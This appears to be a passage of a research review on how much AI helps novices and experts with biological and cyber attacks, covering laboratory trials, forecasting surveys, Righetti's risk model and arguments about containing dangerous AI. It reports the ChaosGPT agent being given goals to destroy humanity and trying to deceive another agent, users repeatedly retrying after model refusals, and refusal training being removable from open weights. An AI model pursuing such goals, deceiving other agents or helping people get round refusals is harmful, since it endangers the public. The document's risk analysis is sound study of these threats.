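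Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than their preregistered main comparison.

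### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so chance could have reversed the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. On the main measure, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

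The trial rules out success on the scale many people expected. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. That would have meant about 21 completions with AI instead of four. But the forecasters were also too optimistic about the internet group, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work is. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is still just inside the trial's interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the result and each other's answers.

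A modest gain on each task could still matter if the gains multiplied. In Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps, a 1.42-fold improvement at each of six steps would make overall success about eight times as likely, assuming the steps are independent. In this trial they weren't. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If the two had been unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but at least 6.6% did, and those who dropped out early succeeded at neither. For the three core tasks together, the pooled model estimated only a 1.32-fold gain, while three independent gains of 1.42 would have multiplied to about 2.9.

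### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment suggests that AI helps novices more. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to do a routine three-day genetic engineering exercise. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet.

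If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The internet group's total after a second attempt is unclear, because the paper reports three out of five but describes only two people finishing.

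The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. While they were designing the study, they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version they eventually used did not seem to do this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Screen and bench

AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with AI, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

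On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them. The study was also less strictly randomized than Active Site's, because only 47 participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two.

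The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. Participants often checked the models' answers or hesitated when two models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Copying can be enough to score well on on-screen questions, but laboratory work also takes a steady hand and the ability to recognise unhealthy cells, which a novice doesn't get from copying correct instructions.

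Hong and colleagues' records support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were no more likely to be correct. An expert might have spotted these mistakes. Most benchmarks also use questions that experts wrote in technical language, and a beginner wouldn't know how to ask them.

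The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more confident that AI helps novices with laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. In the institute's internal studies, novices with AI also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. However, the institute gives no success rate for people without AI in those laboratory studies, and more motivated participants may both use AI more and try harder. In Active Site's study, participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

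Novices don't always gain much from AI on computer-based tasks either. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little training wrote plans for an imaginary attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some had an unreleased AI model and others only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Only the radiological plans met the study's test for "material" uplift, and the biological plans improved least. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model, and a repeat of the test no longer found material uplift.

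The test required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with AI. A model could therefore help somewhat and still not meet this threshold. Nobody could carry out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

Together, the studies suggest that AI helps a novice most with tasks that only require finding the right answer. An attack plan can also be completed on paper, but it has many parts, and the novice gets no feedback when one of them is wrong.

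### Trials of computer attacks

The largest trial so far found that AI gave people little uplift on security challenges, although the extortion cases suggest that it should help more with computer crime than with biology. UK AISI commissioned the trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They set challenges for 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave half of them AI models from 2025. Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder challenges, and the differences between the groups were mostly not significant.

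On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may mainly have helped them get started and stay motivated. The AI refused requests from half of those who had access to it, and 40% of that half had to try at least three more times.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that required no real knowledge of security. The 2025 participants had worked for up to eight hours with a chatbot that gave advice. The user's lack of skill mattered much less with the agent because it did the work itself.

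These were practice targets with known weaknesses and nobody defending them. *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports a more realistic test, in which Claude Code with a 2026 DeepSeek model worked alone against the same network used in an experiment with 40 human participants. It failed to gain a foothold on any internal computer. The two studies used different models as well as different targets, so the worse result can't be attributed entirely to realism.

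Ready-made code helps even when a person still does most of the work. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple attack tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average than those without it.

### Old models and paid volunteers

The Active Site result may not apply to current models, because the models in the trial are now well over a year old. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Righetti, who helped to run it, writes for METR that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He suggests running such trials about twice a year alongside faster tests. If a trial then showed that a released model was more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, which include open-weight models.

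The RAND studies show how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. Results in biology may change more slowly, because an AI agent can take over computer work much more easily than lab work. But this is a guess, because no published lab trial with novices appears to have used 2026 models.

Another objection is that paid volunteers are not determined attackers. Active Site's participants could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. A real attacker could do both, and could continue for a year. But the volunteers came to 37 of the 39 sessions on average, while Righetti expects about half of the real attackers who last a month to quit by the end of the second month. An eight-week trial is therefore a reasonable test of the typical attacker, though it could miss how much AI helps unusually persistent ones.

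The volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack. They didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and no filter blocked their questions. They did the tasks separately and didn't have to turn the results into one continuous process. Righetti says it isn't yet clear whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

### Novices or experts

*LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a response to the trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure for anyone worried about human extinction, because people with training are already closer to being able to cause a catastrophe. They would need less help and would reach that point before novices.

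Righetti's figures partly support this view. At the higher intent rates in his model, laboratory biologists with doctorates would make about one attempt for every 60 by everyone else. They are therefore the greater danger only if each of their attempts is nearly 60 times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible at present, because he assumes that very few untrained people could make a virus at all.

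A specialist who already has an even chance of success can at most double it, whereas a novice with one chance in a thousand could become a hundred times more likely to succeed and still usually fail. Expert uplift therefore looks more urgent now, but if later models gave novices very large uplift, that would matter more because there are so many novices.

Most evidence about trained people comes from AI companies and is based on written work. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write virology protocols with its models. According to *Section 2*, a third-party digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Both of these groups had AI, so the figures show that the newer model was more useful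 than the older one, but not how much either helps beyond what people can find on the internet.

Anthropic has since become more worried. In the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with only basic technical training significant help with known weapons. That is a cautious assumption for choosing safeguards, and MCNAIR's reviewers want Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants. Righetti notes that trials with experts are harder to arrange because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

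### Ability without intent

All of these trials measure ability rather than intent, because the participants were volunteers doing assigned tasks. A trial can help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts has to be estimated from other evidence and is much less certain. The interval for Active Site's pooled estimate spans a factor of about 3.5, while Righetti's two intent rates for science graduates differ by a factor of thirty.

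Belief that AI helps could affect the number of attempted attacks even if the help is modest. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, participants using AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If would-be attackers also overestimate AI, more of them may try, with little better chance of success than before.

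## Forecasts and models of the yearly risk

A trial can estimate how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how likely an epidemic is in a given year. Some researchers have asked experts for that probability directly, while others have estimated how likely each necessary step is and multiplied the results.

### Asking for the number outright

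The largest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). It surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, whose answers Righetti used as an upper bound on the intent rate. About three fifths of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, which would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years.

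Williams and colleagues then described 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked the experts and superforecasters how each would change their forecast. For some of these capabilities, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline. One such capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

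Most respondents didn't expect AI to do this well on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, three months before the study appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably met a second condition by giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5% if taken literally, but that probably reads too much into them. Someone who believes a test is years away, when asked to imagine AI passing it next year, may picture a world where AI in general has advanced much faster than expected. If AI then passes the test without that wider progress, the same person may decide that the test was less important than it looked. A later survey fits this explanation. Some time after August 2025, when o3's result was already public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of 77 people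 about 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. This question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

These figures cover more than misuse by malicious individuals. The later survey counts laboratory leaks as "human-caused", and a state could be responsible for a deliberate release. The panel's answers also varied widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that forecasters in an earlier tournament, the XPT, couldn't agree on how often such events had happened. They did rank biological risk below AI and nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe.

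### How the laboratory trial changed forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the later survey to see whether Active Site's trial with novices would change anyone's mind. The panel had expected far more novices to succeed than actually did, especially with AI. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting that 30% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, whereas superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Virologists may forget how hard the work was to learn because they do it every day, but the panel included only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

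Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This change is small, given that the result surprised most of the panel, but it is reasonable because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and the forecast was for 2028. Many of the ways humans could start an epidemic also don't involve novices.

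The panel's answers about an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026 give a rough idea of how much novices matter. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only a little more than double the risk. The numbers fit a simple rule in which 0.1 points of the original 0.3% grow in proportion to novices' success and the other 0.2 points stay fixed:

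0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%

The same rule gives 1.2% if half the novices succeeded, and the panel's median forecast for that case was 1.3%. So the forecasters seem to have thought that about a third of the present risk depends on how capable novices are.

The forecasters didn't expect such a jump soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. It is hard to know whether these figures are too high or too low, because forecasters have underestimated how well AI does on written tests and overestimated how much it helps people in a laboratory.

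### What safeguards might achieve

Williams and colleagues also asked how far safeguards would reduce the risk. In the more severe of two cases, the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median forecast was 1.25%. They then assumed that AI companies kept the weights of their strongest models private and protected the models against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), and that major economies required makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Under these safeguards, the median forecast fell to 0.4%.

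That removes about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. However, some of the fall comes from checks on DNA orders, which would stop some attackers who never used a model. Keeping a model's weights private would achieve little if somebody had already published an equally capable open-weight model.

The experts were also judging measures that nobody had tested together, and their answers were not entirely consistent. An AI that lets half of all non-experts make a virus is surely more dangerous than one that does well on a troubleshooting test, yet the median forecast was lower for the first (1.25% against 1.5%). The survey is decent evidence that specialists expect safeguards to help a great deal, but I would not rely on the exact size of the reduction.

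### A warning from 2005

An earlier survey suggests treating all these numbers with caution. Righetti notes that in 2005, experts surveyed for the US senator Richard Lugar estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No nuclear attack or mass-casualty biological attack followed. Insurgents in Iraq did put chlorine in bombs in 2007, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack.

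Even if the forecast event clearly did not happen, that would be weak evidence against the forecast, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. A forecast of 0.3% for a single year is even harder to check.

### Righetti's six factors

Righetti's model breaks the risk into parts, so that a critic can point to the number they dispute. It covers only epidemics that lone actors start deliberately, and it multiplies six factors:

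people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths

"People" means those with a given level of education who can afford the equipment, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a virus in a proper laboratory, allowing for how soon most would give up. Operational success is the share of those who could also do it in the real world, which would require getting materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Intent is the yearly rate of serious attempts. Escalation is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people, and the last factor is the number of deaths if it does.

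For a world without much help from AI, Righetti's main text gives these figures:

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do both | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

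Multiplying the last two rows gives the yearly chance that each group releases a virus:

- Biologists with doctorates: 22,000 × 0.3 per million = 0.66%
- Science and engineering graduates: 100,000 × 0.03 per million = 0.30%
- Everyone else: 49,000 × 0.01 per million = 0.05%

The total is about 1% a year. At about 2.6 attempts a year, fewer than one in 250 would end in a release.

Most releases would not cause an epidemic. Righetti gives a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design and an 80% chance that it spreads. Together these give a 16% chance that a release causes an epidemic, which Righetti rounds to 20%. With a 1% chance of a release each year, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.2%, or one every 500 years on average.

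### Why the simulation gives 0.15%

For the published estimate, Righetti gives each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a value from every range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median result is 0.15% a year, a little lower than the 0.2% from multiplying by hand. 90% of the results lie between 0.02% and 1.4%.

The gap comes from the number of able people. Twenty million graduates times 1% times 26% is 52,000, but the table has 100,000. The larger number may be an average over the simulated results, since a few extreme results raise an average but hardly affect the median. Or the count may use an operational success rate of 50%, which Righetti mentions in the text but not in the table. Multiplying the listed rates all the way through gives a 0.77% chance of a release and a 0.15% chance of an epidemic, the same as the simulation.

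The difference between the median and the average matters more for deaths. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, and reports a median of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. Someone weighing the cost of prevention should use the average, because most of the deaths come from the worst cases. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for quantities this skewed, the range implies an average of roughly 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year.

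Righetti's summary tables also mislabel operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". They give 67% for biologists with doctorates and either 26% or 33% for the other groups, but similar figures in the main text are the share who succeed. Read literally, the tables would mean that police and other obstacles stop most specialists and let most novices through.

The mistake hardly affects the total. With the summary's labels and the 26% figure, the risk of an epidemic is 0.16% instead of 0.15%. But it lowers specialists' share of that risk from 76% to 36%, which would be a serious error for anyone using the table to decide whom to watch.

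### What AI changes in the model

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes a trial has found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. In the assumed trial, AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory.

Laboratory success then rises to 40% for biologists with doctorates, 11% for graduates and 1% for everyone else. Righetti also doubles the intent rate for the two less skilled groups, because people are more likely to try something they expect to work. Operational success stays the same, on the assumption that AI's help with planning makes up for the lower natural ability of the people who now get that far. Using the listed rates for both cases gives:

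| Yearly chance of a release | Without much AI help | Share | AI scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.59% | 76% | 1.17% | 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.16% | 20% | 3.43% | 61% |
| Everyone else | 0.03% | 3% | 1.04% | 18% |
| All groups | 0.77% | | 5.64% | |
| Chance of an epidemic (20% of releases) | 0.15% | | 1.13% | |

The simulation gives 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%. The risk from specialists doubles, but their share of the total falls from about three quarters to about a fifth. Vetting people who work in virology laboratories would address most of the risk in the left-hand columns but little in the right-hand ones.

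In the simulation, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the people who gain the ability belong to groups that are less likely to try.

Much of the increase depends on Righetti's guess that intent would double. Without that doubling, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Three of the model's reviewers declined to raise the intent rate because they thought it too speculative.

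The median estimate of expected deaths in this scenario rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per life. That would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. In a further scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because the average epidemic is four times as deadly.

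Active Site's trial found no gain close to ten percentage points from mid-2025 models, so there is no sign that those models had reached Righetti's threshold, although the trial didn't test that threshold directly. The 6.6% success rate of its internet-only group doesn't show that Righetti's 1% for graduates is too low, because Righetti's figure includes people who give up after a month.

### What the reviewers thought

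Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% in the main AI scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but they don't independently confirm them, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures and reasoning.

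The individual answers varied much more. For several factors, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. Uncertainty also grew as the factors accumulated, with the reviewers' typical range spanning a factor of about ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The median superforecaster thought intent was about three times as common as Righetti did.

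Righetti's baseline also looks high beside the surveys. The model's range for deaths starts at 100,000, so nearly all of its epidemics would be large enough to count in the surveys. Lone attackers would account for about half of the 0.3% that forecasters gave for all human causes, including laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes. That is a large share for a kind of attack with no precedent. The estimates come from different people and are very uncertain, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the historical record also suggests that Righetti's intent rates are too high.

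### How much depends on intent

Because the model multiplies its factors, changing any one of them tenfold for every group changes the risk tenfold. Intent is the factor with the least evidence. Righetti's 90% range for biologists with doctorates runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million a year, a factor of a hundred.

Righetti's appendix gives an intent rate thirty times lower than the one the main text uses for science graduates. If the true rates were thirty times lower for every group, the baseline risk would fall from 0.15% a year to about 0.005%, or one epidemic in 20,000 years, and the risk in the AI scenario would fall from 1.05% to 0.035%. On these figures, a world with very helpful AI and few attackers is safer than one with unhelpful AI and as many attackers as Righetti assumed.

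Uncertainty about intent is therefore larger than the estimated effect of AI. However, whichever intent rate is right, the risk in the AI scenario is about seven times the baseline, provided that AI changes intent by the same proportion. This makes the model more reliable for comparing scenarios or safeguards than for estimating how many people will die. A government still needs the absolute figure to decide whether an expensive safeguard is worth the money, and a thirtyfold error could easily reverse that decision.

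Intent and ability also reinforce each other. Righetti changed the figures for science graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their rate of intent to one per million kept them below 33,000. Doing both raised expected deaths above 100,000. If better tools also attracted more attackers, an analysis of ability alone would leave out this combined effect.

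### Cybercrime, where attacks are common

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, built similar models for cyberattacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the cost of a successful attack.

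Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly damage is $50 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the damage roughly doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. SaferAI's results are somewhat similar, in that all four factors contributed to the increase across the nine scenarios and none was consistently the most important.

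The researchers took their no-AI baseline from police, government and industry data, mostly from the previous two or three years. They divided each attack into steps. For each step, an expert estimated how much the chance of success would rise if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular hacking problem. The problems came from two public tests, so the researchers could link a model's score to an estimate of damage. They then ran simulations like Righetti's.

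In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was much larger when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every problem in both tests. All of these estimates assume that attackers can use the AI's full abilities without being limited by safeguards. The tests measure technical hacking, so they are a poor guide to how well AI helps a criminal deceive people.

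Most of the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude play five different experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both assessed, Claude's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

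The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the disagreement suggests that it is hard to predict how many more criminals AI will attract, even in cybercrime, where many attacks have been recorded. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

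Researchers should be able to detect such mistakes in models of cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, researchers will know they need to revise it. Righetti's model has no comparable check. Even if AI had already raised the risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the next ten years.

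## Containment when someone wants the danger loose

In Righetti's model, a very helpful AI raises the risk of an epidemic about sevenfold, mostly because it makes many more people able to start one. System containment, which isolates an AI system so that it can't act on the outside world, doesn't prevent that increase. It protects people from the system, but only for as long as whoever runs the system wants it isolated.

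Isolating a model helps guard against accidents and against an AI with goals of its own, but a malicious owner can choose not to isolate it. Suppose a company keeps its strongest model on computers with no outside connection, and the isolation works perfectly. A year later, another developer trains an equally capable model and gives it open access to outside systems because he wants it to act on them. The company's precautions have no effect on his model, or on one that a user downloads and runs at home.

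### Who might do this on purpose

*Unethical Research* lists eleven groups that might create a harmful AI, including doomsday cults and people seeking suicide by AI. Militaries, governments and corporations might build one to dominate their rivals. Criminals might want one to act for them to avoid the risk and responsibility. Other groups are people who deny that AI is dangerous and ignore precautions to prove it, and unethical safety researchers who build a troublesome system to justify their funding. The deniers expect no harm, so they would not count as malicious individuals. Pistono and Yampolskiy stress how many such people there could be, but they give no estimate for any group.

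Some people might release an AI out of sympathy or principle. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to form emotional bonds with AI companions and some to demand that the companions become autonomous. They also quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who regards succession to AI as inevitable and thinks "we should not resist" it. Holding that opinion is very different from planning to release an AI, but someone who acted on it, knowing that many people might die, would fit the definition of a malicious individual without hating anybody.

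### ChaosGPT

The best-known attempt to set a destructive AI loose was closer to a stunt. In April 2023 somebody took Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks on its own, told it to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", and set it to run until it succeeded. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent, called ChaosGPT, searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found an article about a Soviet hydrogen bomb. It then tried to recruit a second AI agent, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the second agent, failed, and went back to searching. When Vice described the project, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

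ChaosGPT failed because the model was weak. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service. OpenAI could therefore have cut it off at any time.

Neither limit is as firm now. In 2026 UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model stalled at step 11 of 32. The network had no active defenders, and getting a third of the way through it is very far from destroying humanity. But the model worked without human help, and anyone can run it on hardware its developer can't switch off.

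The episode is weak evidence about intent, because the user may have been joking. But someone did give an AI agent this goal almost as soon as it was easy to do.

### Easier instructions

ChaosGPT's user stated its goals in a few phrases of ordinary English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) had presented this way of setting goals as a safety advantage in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act. It takes its goals in plain language and stores them in readable form, so its owner is less likely to specify the wrong goal by accident and can see what the agent is planning.

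Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts all this but argues that if language agents make it easier to give an AI the goals its owner intends, they also make it easier to give it harmful ones. More people will then build harmful systems, partly because the systems will be more useful to them and partly because people without programming skills will be able to try. Some could be tempted to try even if they are wrong that it has become easy. Yum concludes that language agents will probably do more harm than good.

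Yum considers the objection that an AI with the wrong goals is already dangerous, so a malicious owner adds little danger. He replies that AI mistakes are often harmless, as when a program meant to write Christmas carols produces nonsense, but an AI that reliably pursues a destructive goal is nearly always dangerous.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a reply to Yum, Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse may become easier but says Yum compares the wrong things. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as surveillance, would come from better AI whether or not anyone made it easier to direct. Yum also leaves out the catastrophe that language agents are meant to prevent, in which a highly capable AI competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. To illustrate with invented figures, if easier goal-setting raised the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1% to 2% but cut the chance of one caused by unintended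 goals from 5% to 2%, the total chance of catastrophe would fall from about 6% to about 4%.

Kirk-Giannini is right that Yum hasn't shown the net effect to be harmful. But Yum is still right that making an AI do what its owner wants offers no protection from the owner, and this more modest claim is the one that matters for containment. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful orders, as the agent that ChaosGPT tried to recruit refused, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily.

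### Keeping the capability scarce

Technology containment tries to keep the dangerous capability away from such owners altogether. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the best-known case for it in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He uses "containment" broadly to mean the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology through engineering, company practice, law and treaties. He thinks AI and synthetic biology require it because they improve very quickly, have uses almost everywhere, can increasingly operate without people, and let small groups have enormous effects.

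Suleyman also doubts that containment is possible. One chapter of his book is called "Containment Is Not Possible", though a later one is called "Containment Must Be Possible". He argues that useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread. His main exception is nuclear weapons, but he considers it only partial because several states have them and there have been alarming near misses. With AI, states fear falling behind, companies want profits and researchers want to publish. He also fears that controls strict enough to work would require oppressive surveillance. One of his ten proposed steps is to use choke points, such as the few firms that make the most advanced chips. He expects this to buy time but not to stop the technology.

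Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turn the idea into a programme modelled on the control of weapons of mass destruction. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they propose three levers:

- Chips. Governments would track where high-end AI chips are and stop smuggling, much as they control fissile material.
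- Weights. Developers would protect the parameters of their most advanced models from theft.
- Safeguards. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

They regard parts of this as straightforward engineering, such as adding location tracking to chips. It is much harder to enforce export rules and guard against insiders who leak a model for ideological reasons, because each solution tends to create new problems.

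Chip controls would barely affect the retired technician who wants to end human life, because he only needs to run a model, not train one. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best AI from a year or less earlier. He could also rent a larger model cheaply. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model. Chip controls could still help indirectly by limiting how many organisations can train a powerful model and then publish it.

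That indirect effect matters because a capability stays scarce only if every organisation that has it withholds it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that if several research groups could release a dangerous model, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a release is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and once that happens, protecting the weights at the others achieves little.

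### How long the lead lasts

The lag between the first closed model with a given capability and the first open-weight model to match it shows how well containment works in practice. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on 3 December 2026 using an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

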